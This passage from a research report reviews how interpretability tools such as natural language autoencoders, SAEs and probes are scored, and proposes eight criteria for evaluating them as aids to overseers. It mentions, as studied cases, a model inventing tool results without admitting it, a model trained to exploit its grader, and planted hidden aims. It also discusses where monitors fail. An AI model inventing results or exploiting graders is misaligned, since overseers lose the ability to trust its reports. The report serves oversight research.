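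The test is so hard because a false claim barely changes the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation. That angle was about 22 degrees before the explanation was changed. Falsifying one claim increased it by an average of 0.06 degrees, while using another conversation's explanation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as falsifying a claim did.

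The score may still weakly favor true explanations. When Denamganaï swapped a word mechanically, without trying to falsify a claim, the unedited explanation scored higher than the altered copy about half the time. It beat the false accounts slightly more often. Applying a small trained classifier to the reconstructor's output might also help separate true accounts from false ones. The classifier distinguished explanations from superficially altered copies with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine similarity used in the main test, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on the false accounts.

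A more serious weakness is that the experiment assumes the NLA's original explanations are true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the assertions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted, although they used different texts from this experiment's. If the original claims were often false, many of the comparisons were between two false accounts, where a result near 50% would be expected. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. But this would not help an overseer, who would still be reading mostly false explanations.

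### Which claims the score depends on

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested explanations from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The full explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 1,517 claims tested, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when replaced.

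The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But other checks suggest that the reconstruction depends mainly on the general subject. It survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words. Simple classifiers trained on the activations were about three times worse at recovering specific facts than at recovering the general subject, so many of the details may not be in the activation. A verbalizer that mentions details missing from the activation is guessing, and a wrong guess rarely lowers the score.

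Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the correct content of every activation was known. In all five runs with normal training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false words that the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto exposed them by switching to a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's text. Changing the coded words damaged the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8% to 23% with the second. Changing true claims still damaged the reconstruction when the second reconstructor was used.

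It is less clear whether NLAs for real language models use such codes. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as an explanation from another conversation would have, so the exact wording seems to matter little. But like Anthropic's own paraphrasing test, this one would not expose a code in which "king" stands for a treaty. Switching reconstructors could. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin tried a version of this with released NLAs, giving explanations written for one model to another model's reconstructor. The explanations still worked, but the switch lowered reconstruction quality by about 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added. Some of that loss may come from differences between the models.

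### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a philosophical argument that a better score cannot establish what an explanation says about a model's processing. They imagine an explanation which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the state. The part about softening bad news characterises it, by saying what it does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

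1. An explanation is faithful only if the state really plays the role that the explanation gives it.
2. To rebuild an activation, a text has to identify the state, but it does not have to say what the state does.
3. The score compares vectors, so it credits a clause only for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation.
4. A false account of the state's role can bring the reconstruction as close as a true one.
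5. A high score therefore does not show that the account of the state's role is true.

Changing the explanation to say that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector. Altering the model's state could distinguish the two explanations, because they predict different effects on its behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers advise treating NLA explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available where overseers most need them. Researchers know a test model's hidden aim because they planted it, but nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model.

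The argument correctly shows that a high score doesn't prove an explanation true, but the score can still be evidence. If true claims usually improved the reconstruction more than false ones did, a high score would make an explanation more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak tendency like this when they deleted claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score seems to track how close a claim is to the subject, because related false claims affected it more than unrelated ones. All of those claims were about the source text, so the result provides little evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

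The best reply comes from experiments in which editing an explanation changed the model's behaviour. When "reward" was replaced with "penalty", the edited word described something the model was taking into account, and the model responded as one would expect from the new description. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but argue that the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score, which would have been just as high for a false description that produced the same vector.

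They are right about where the evidence came from. Still, the experiment shows that a reconstructor can make interventions easier, and Šekrst and Geld recommend using it this way. If editing a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can use the difference between the two versions to steer the model and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

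### Claims about the text and claims about the model

The experiments by Zhang and Turner, Lek and colleagues, Denamganaï and Dingeto all check claims about the text or scene the model read, not claims about the model's own processing. An explanation can be right about one and wrong about the other. If a model misreads a passage, a faithful explanation of its activation would describe the passage incorrectly. An NLA could also describe every passage correctly and still be wrong about what the model intends. A high rate of false claims about the text is a reason to treat claims about the model's processing with caution, but it does not measure how often those claims are wrong.

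In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests that come closer to the model's processing, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. In one, they asked Qwen to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, after removing documents that stated or directly implied the answer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the document. The explanations revealed something that Qwen represented but could not reliably report. But age, period and native language are facts about where a text came from, and recovering them doesn't show what Qwen does with them.

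In another test, a judge had to work out from an NLA explanation whether Qwen had answered a question wrongly because a wrong option was marked. Qwen first saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers checked whether the mark had misled Qwen by removing it and asking again. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 training steps but not in the remaining 400, and none of the team's improvements to the NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

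They also gave Qwen office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of those activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the result as invented. Only about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts met the same standard. The results were too noisy to compare different NLAs.

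These tests show that an experimenter can sometimes create a case with a known answer, which weakens the claim that researchers have nothing to check such explanations against. They also give another reason not to rely on reconstruction instead. As training continued, explanations became worse at naming the method Qwen had used to solve a maths problem and at revealing a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may have helped the reconstructor too little to be included in a short text.

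### Rewarding accuracy directly

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model raise the reward for verifiably true claims and lower it for verifiably false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had added to the activations.

Explanations became vague when the NLA was rewarded for accuracy throughout training. One passage described a Korean-language programme offering Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The explanation from the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The second explanation is more accurate, but mainly because it is less specific.

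The judge could check claims only against the source text and its likely continuations, and it was told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. The reward therefore does not directly train the NLA to describe the model's reasoning correctly. It could even make the explanations riskier to use, if readers who find the claims about the text accurate start to trust the claims about the model's inner state too.

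### Decodability supervision

Dingeto proposes changing the model instead of the NLA. In decodability supervision, researchers choose some content in advance and train the model to keep it readable in its activations. They attach simple linear classifiers to one layer and add the classifiers' error to the model's usual training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

In Dingeto's method, RECAP, the weight w sets how much readability counts. After training, a new probe tests whether the content is readable, because the classifiers used in training might have adapted to the model in ways that would not help anyone else read it.

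In the artificial stories and scenes, probes could read the chosen content perfectly, and the models' predictions barely got worse. New NLAs trained on these models described that content correctly almost every time, and the private codes did not appear.

The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. With 64 chosen words, the additional loss was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. An NLA's claims that one of these words was in the passage were correct 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% for a model trained without the method. A probe did better than the NLA at reading the same activations, so Dingeto recommends using the NLA to generate claims and the probe to check them. The probe separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the method.

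The probe was also harder to fool than the reconstruction score. Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with the false word that gave the best score, which removed about 87% of the penalty for the false word. The probe still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, because it reads the activation, which edits to the text don't change. Without decodability supervision, a probe did no better than guessing.

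The method gave no advantage for words outside the chosen list. With 512 words on the list instead of 64, the additional loss rose to between 0.14 and 0.20. Developers would also have to keep the classifiers in place during any further training, because readability otherwise faded within a few hundred steps.

Decodability supervision shows that a model stores some content, but not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations at the supervised layer, the model's behaviour barely changed. Developers would also need labelled examples of whatever they wanted to keep readable, and labelling whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim is much harder than labelling whether a word appears in a passage.

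## Criteria for a better score

Engineers who measure image quality ran into many of the problems described so far before interpretability researchers did, and what they learned suggests several requirements for a better score. Unlike images, activations can't be judged by eye, which makes good scores harder to design. But researchers can run the rest of the model on an activation and see what happens, which they can't do with a photograph.

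### What carries over from images

Photographs with the same MSE can look almost perfect or badly damaged. Errors of the same length in an activation can also change a model's predictions by very different amounts, so distance doesn't measure how much an error matters in images or in activations.

An average score can stay high even when rare features are lost. Reconstructed knee scans with high SSIM scores were missing a small bone spur, and an SAE can miss the rarest half of the features in a synthetic dataset and still explain over 99% of the variance.

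Scores also become less reliable when someone trains a model to improve them. Networks trained on some image metrics learned to produce rippled edges that the metrics did not penalise. NLAs learned to reconstruct activations better, but did not make clearly fewer false claims.

### Where the comparison fails

Decades of people judging which of two photographs is closer to a third have shown which image metrics to trust. People can't rate activations this way, because they can't tell what an activation means by looking at it. The nearest equivalent for SAEs is a test in Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. A person sees five short passages, four of which activate a latent, and picks the one that doesn't. Across 56 latents, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank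 correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model can stand in for a human rater on this task.

But the human raters were the researchers themselves, and they judged whether the passages had something in common, whereas someone rating photographs compares a copy with its original. A latent can pass the odd-one-out test without matching anything the model has learned, just as latents from randomised models got good interpretability scores.

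People use photographs for many purposes, but a model's later layers use an activation in one fixed way, so researchers can measure the effect of any reconstruction error directly. They can also change an activation and check whether the model behaves as an explanation predicts. This test covers only states that affect the model's output on the texts tested, so it can miss a hidden aim that rarely affects the output.

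Medical imaging is a closer comparison than photography. Imaging researchers put known defects into simulated patients and count how many an observer finds. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by planting facts in a model.

### Where the eight criteria come from

No single proposal covers all the criteria below. The comparison with random baselines comes from Korznikov and colleagues, most of the stability tests from Chanin, and the use of equally specific false accounts from Denamganaï. Lek and colleagues proposed using judges who each see only part of the evidence. Several groups have proposed measuring what a tool adds to the transcript. The combined list and the emphasis on costs, worst cases, absolute units and training against the score are this report's own, drawn from the failures in earlier sections.

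### Criterion 1: name the question and the cost of each error

FVE weights every direction by its variance, but nobody has decided that variance is what an overseer cares about. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms and concepts inside a network, describes a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important". Researchers should make that claim openly and in advance, as medical physicists do before they test a scanner. A benchmark for overseers would specify a question about the model, a set of models and transcripts, a reader, and a score for how well the reader answers the question.

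The score should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a deliberate deception, and an overseer can choose between two hypothetical tools. In the table, the unit of harm is one wasted check.

| | Deceptions caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 1,000 checks | Cost if a miss equals 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 9 | 500 | 1,500 | 550 |
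| Tool B | 6 | 50 | 4,050 | 250 |

Tool A is better than Tool B if a missed deception would be a disaster, but worse if it would only be a nuisance. An AUC can't show which tool to use, because it averages over all possible cut-offs and an overseer has to pick one. Denamganaï makes a related point that the rival-accounts test compares accounts within each conversation, which in effect allows a different cut-off for each conversation, while a deployed monitor has to use the same cut-off throughout. Denamganaï suggests setting that cut-off so that 1% of harmless control cases raise an alarm, and then reporting how many real cases the monitor catches.

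### Criterion 2: beat tools that should fail

A good score means little if a broken tool gets nearly the same one. Korznikov and colleagues turned their experiments with partly random SAEs into a protocol for anyone proposing a new design:

1. Train the three partly random versions as baselines, on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE.
2. Score all four on every measure used to argue that the new SAE has learned meaningful features.
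3. Repeat with several seeds where possible.
4. Report the gap on each measure separately, without reducing them to a single pass or fail.

The gap between trained SAEs and baselines is easier to interpret when both scores are measured relative to guessing. Korznikov and colleagues summarise their probing results as 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.69 for the baselines, where guessing scores 0.50. The baselines therefore achieved 0.19/0.22, or 86%, of the trained SAE's lead over guessing. They also came close to trained SAEs on cross-entropy loss and KL, so behavioural scores need to be compared with baselines too.

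For text explanations, a suitable baseline is an explanation written for a different activation. If a reader does as well with it as with the right one, the right one has given the reader no information specific to this activation.

Chanin's audit provides two more controls. The first is to score a perfect tool, which should get the top score but did not on SCR. The second is to test a tool on questions it should be unable to answer. Chanin's SAEs had room for only about a quarter of the features in the synthetic data. The correlation between TPP scores with 10 deleted latents and how well the SAEs had recovered features was 0.42 on tasks about features the SAEs had no room for, but −0.03 on tasks about features they did have room for. TPP scores evidently depended on something other than what TPP's users wanted to measure.

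### Criterion 3: find planted facts, including rare and faint ones

In ordinary use, nobody knows what an activation contains. Researchers can get around this by causing an internal state themselves, so that they know the right answer. Denamganaï describes three ways to do it:

- Steering. Researchers push the model's activations in a chosen direction and leave the transcript unchanged. The same transcript then goes with two different internal states, so anyone who reads only the transcript has to guess. The drawback is that the altered activations may be unlike any that the tool met in training.
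- Hidden instructions. Researchers tell the model to adopt some persona, then remove the instruction from the transcript that the reader sees. The resulting state is more natural, but it still came from text in the prompt.
- Fine-tuning. Researchers train the aim into the model, as in the audit of the model that exploited its grader. This comes closest to an aim that a model might acquire by accident.

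The researchers then need to use another method to check that the planting worked. Denamganaï notes that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so a tool that finds no lie in such a model may be right.

Planted facts can also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, which simple tools can reveal. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on how researchers train the behaviour into the model. Its main results exclude SAEs because they were too noisy on prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. A fair test should therefore plant the same fact in several ways.

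The scoring should not use the answer either. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes tests that run a tool at two or three layers and report the highest score for finding the planted behaviour. That score is reasonable for comparing one model with a planted behaviour to another, but it overstates what the tool would achieve in practice, because an investigator who did not know the behaviour could not tell which layer had come closest to it.

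Researchers can find out what a tool misses by planting a fact at several strengths and frequencies and recording the detection rate at each. The tool might find 95% of facts that account for 1% of the variance, but only 20% of those that account for 0.01%. FVE would hardly change if the tool missed all the fainter facts.

The report should give the detection rate for the worst facts as well as the average. Because the worst of many noisy results will look bad partly by chance, researchers should retest those facts on new examples. They also need enough trials, because a tool that finds a fact in all of n independent trials could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% after 30 trials without a miss, and 1% after about 300.

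SAE latents need a similar test, because people usually judge a latent by the passages that activate it and never see the ones it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a latent, then measured how many of them activated it. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these misses, since human raters found 79% of a sample of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for new passages that activated the latent.

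Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, which reconstruction scores would not have shown. But the method needs 15 activating passages for each latent from 2 million tokens, so it excludes latents that rarely activate. Of 10,000 latents sampled from an SAE with a million, only 2,061 passed this filter and a second one. An overseer looking for signs of rare misbehaviour would be most interested in latents this test excludes.

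### Criterion 4: separate true accounts from equally specific false ones

An explanation can identify an activation among a thousand others and still contain false claims. Denamganaï therefore proposes testing tools on rival accounts that match the true one in length, style and detail but change one claim. The score is the average share of rivals that the true account beats. Guessing gives 50% regardless of the number of rivals, so results from different tests can be compared.

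Such a test needs rival accounts that are false. When Denamganaï asked a language model to change one claim, a judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of cases. Some edits just replaced a word with a synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages". The true account also needs checking, and planting a fact would help. If researchers steer a model towards one of two aims, they know which of two equally detailed accounts is right.

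The same idea works for SAE latents. Delisle and Tan tested each latent's description on passages where that latent was inactive but another with a similar direction was active. These passages are harder to reject than random ones. Two language models each wrote descriptions and tested the other's.

For text explanations, Lek and colleagues hide the source text from the judge who answers questions. Otherwise the judge could answer from the source, and the explanation would get credit for those answers.

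Their main measure of useful information, hard-negative separation, compares the right explanation with one written for a similar text that has a different answer. It has two parts:

separation = log(p_right / p_none) + log(p_none / p_other)

Here p_right, p_none and p_other are the probabilities that the judge answers correctly when given the right explanation, no explanation, and the other text's explanation. An explanation containing only the information that someone lent a book scores about zero on the question of who lent it.

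Researchers should report both parts of the separation. For a question with two answers and no other clues, p_none is 0.5, so the first part can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the second has no upper limit. If p_right is 0.90 and p_other is 0.10, the parts are 0.59 and 1.61, for a separation of 2.20. If the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, the separation more than doubles to 4.60, although the reader with the right explanation has only gone from 90% to 99%.

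### Criterion 5: report absolute units and the baseline

The percentage of loss recovered can be high despite a large drop in performance if the baseline is poor, as it was for the SAE that recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. Papers should therefore report the model's loss with the original, reconstructed and deleted activations, along with the deletion method and the KL divergence. They should also report the number of active latents or the length of the text, since increasing either nearly always allows better reconstruction.

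*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) follows the useful rule of reporting every number with either a control or the smallest effect the method could have detected. The paper comes from a research programme in which several apparent findings disappeared when someone checked the instrument.

The same paper uses a measure called the participation ratio, which would be a helpful companion to FVE. If λᵢ is the variance along axis i, after rotating the axes so that positions along them are uncorrelated, then

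participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio equals the number of dimensions if variance is spread evenly, and approaches 1 as a single direction dominates. In the first section's example, with variances of 99 and 1, it is 10,000/9,802, or about 1.02. It is also barely above 1 for the Qwen-2.5-7B activations that Delisle and Tan studied, where all directions but one together held about 1/890 of the variance. A value this low indicates that FVE mostly measures how well the tool rebuilds one direction.

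### Criterion 6: give the same answer again

For stability, running the same test twice on one tool should give about the same score, and retraining the tool from a new seed should give about the same score and the same latents or claims. SAEs often learn different latents when retrained from a new seed, even when their reconstruction scores hardly vary.

Chanin lists five properties that a good measure of SAE quality should have:

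- It rises with true quality, wherever researchers know the true features.
- It improves as the SAE trains.
- It hardly changes when someone repeats the test with a new seed.
- It separates different SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
- It ranks SAEs in the same order under settings that should not matter.

Many current measures can't reliably rank similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On several measures, including probing with a single latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. Someone who trained each variant once would have chosen largely by luck. Averaging over four independent runs halves the noise, so researchers can often fix this by training more runs.

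Repeatable scores can still be wrong. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the latents would pass stability tests as long as it gave the same answer each time.

### Criterion 7: hold up when someone trains on the score

Researchers will eventually optimise any popular score, either by training on it directly or by keeping whichever designs score best. A test of the score should therefore include some deliberate optimisation:

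1. Train the tool on the score for much longer than usual.
2. At regular intervals, measure the tool on planted facts or human judgments that play no part in the training.
3. Note where the score keeps rising while the separate measure stalls or falls. Beyond that point, a higher score is no longer evidence of a better tool.

A more direct method is to look for tools with the same score but very different quality, as in the search that made an image look better or worse while holding its MSE constant. For example, the NLA trained first on false statements nearly matched the normal NLA's FVE but produced far fewer true claims.

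Better scores will need to be tested again once people train on them. Rewarding NLAs for accuracy throughout training made their explanations vague. Denamganaï suggests adding rival accounts to NLA training. This might teach an NLA to rule out false claims, or only to reject the kinds of edit used in training. To tell which, researchers would need to test it on new rival accounts from a different writer, with kinds of falsehood absent from training.

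### Criterion 8: measure what a reader gains beyond the transcript

An explanation can be accurate and add nothing, because an overseer can usually read the transcript. The relevant quantity is

gain = score with transcript and tool − score with transcript alone

Denamganaï argues that a tool can add information only on questions that the transcript leaves open, such as what the model intends. If the transcript is enough to answer a question, a reader who also sees the activations cannot do better than an ideal reader of the transcript alone.

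Many tests do not account for what a reader could learn from the text alone. According to Denamganaï, Millicent Li and colleagues found that a reader could solve existing benchmarks for activation-to-text tools using only the transcripts. Avi Parrack and colleagues measured how much a deception monitor improved when it could also see a probe's scores. The scores helped only slightly, and they made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the text already showed whether the model was telling the truth.

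### CHIVE: predicting what would change a model's behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied this criterion to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour and works out its causes by editing prompts. It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
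2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An Opus agent makes 10 to 15 changes to the prompt. After each change, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function that picks a random number. Gemma usually gave the wrong range. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error rate fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30.

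Each investigation yields up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible, because the agent had thought them worth testing. After removing vague, unreliable and confounded cases, Karvonen and colleagues were left with 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

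Claude Opus 4.8 then read each transcript and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs, it could also call an NLA, an SAE, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) up to five times. None of the tools helped. On Gemma, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro read the transcripts instead.

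The readers used the tools and sometimes benefited. In the random-number case, the NLA explanation mentioned a number "between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the output was misleading or left out what mattered. The outputs nearly always mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the reader could already see, but rarely connected them. Among claims where the edit changed the behaviour, NLA explanations explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6%.

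This helps explain why the same kinds of tool do better in audits of planted behaviour. Fine-tuning can make the activations contain a concept that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. The causes that CHIVE finds, however, are ordinary parts of the prompt.

Tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered, but a test by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that investigators often need more help choosing between hypotheses than finding them. The test used four cases from the paper that introduced NLAs. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts. For the English prompt that Claude answered in Russian, Opus 4.1 put the faulty training data first in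 nine of ten attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have included hints by accident.

CHIVE has limits as a test of what overseers need. Anyone who can run the model can also run the edit, so predicting the result has no direct use. The behaviours are mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas safety investigators often need to know what a model believed or whether it was hiding something. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader could score, because some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. The readers could not edit prompts or activations, because that would have given them the answer or something close to it.

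A blog post on the same work, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), applies the result to Anthropic's own safety reports, which may state that a model saw a shortcut as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut without that belief, a causal claim of the kind the tools did not help with. The post recommends treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by intervening, and reporting what the transcript shows separately from what only the tool revealed.

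### Five scores against the criteria

The table applies the criteria to five scores from earlier sections. "Auditing success" is how often an auditor with the tool finds a planted aim, compared with an auditor without it.

| Criterion | FVE | Loss recovered | Sparse probing | Hard-negative separation | Auditing success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and costs | No | No | Question only | Question only | Question only |
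| 2. Beats baselines | Partly: separates trained from random SAEs, but not trained from random models | Weakly | Weakly | Yes, mismatched text is built in | Yes |
| 3. Rare and faint facts | No | No | Only with labelled examples | Partly | One planted aim at a time |
| 4. True against false accounts | No | No | No | Partly: tells texts apart, does not check each claim | Final answer only |
| 5. Absolute units | No | No | Yes | Yes, if both parts appear | Yes |
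| 6. Stability | Score yes, latents no | Score unclear, latents no | Good with 113 datasets | Little tested | Depends on layer and planting method |
| 7. Survives training | No | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 8. Gain beyond transcript | No | No | No | No | Yes, for planted aims |

Auditing success meets the most criteria, but each audit tests only one or a few aims, and the planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones. Auditing success also doesn't count false accusations unless some of the audited models have no hidden aim. Sparse probing scores can also reach their maximum too early. In Chanin's synthetic tests, probes that used 16 latents were over 99% accurate on single features for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

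### Cost and missing ground truth

The stricter tests take more money and computing time than FVE, but not a prohibitive amount. A CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, and a full evaluation run costs about $3,300, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours each on one graphics processor, so their protocol with three seeds would take 4 × 3 × 12 = 144 hours. FVE needs almost no money or computing time by comparison. It makes sense to use FVE during training, baselines and repeated runs when choosing a design, and planted facts and tests with readers before anyone relies on the tool.

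More money can't solve the lack of ground truth, because no experiment can label the hidden aims of an ordinary model. Overseers most need a tool in cases where there is nothing to check it against. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the best available substitute is a test with known answers whose questions resemble the real ones. If a tool fails such a test, that suggests it will do badly on harder cases. Passing is weaker evidence, because it carries over only as far as the test resembles real use. Tests built with steering, hidden instructions and fine-tuning have different flaws, so a tool that succeeds on all three deserves more trust than one that succeeds on only one.

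### When a reconstruction score is enough

Some jobs need only an accurate reconstruction. An engineer who wants to compress activations for storage, or replace part of a network with one that takes less compute, can use squared error together with KL divergence. Nobody has to interpret the result, so its parts don't need to be meaningful.

FVE is also useful for tracking one training run, comparing close variants of one design, and detecting broken tools. For example, it would reveal an SAE with a shuffled decoder, which probing and interpretability scores failed to detect.

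It can even give an overseer a guarantee, if the overseer knows which direction matters and how much of the variance it carries. The error along one direction cannot exceed the total error. If the direction carries a share v of the variance, then

share of that direction lost ≤ (1 − FVE) / v

With v = 0.05 and an FVE of 0.999, the tool has lost at most 2% of the direction's variance. With v = 0.0001 and the same FVE, the limit is 1,000%, which rules out nothing. The guarantee is an average over the text used to measure FVE. It covers what a decoder can rebuild from the tool's output, which may be more than a person can learn by reading that output.
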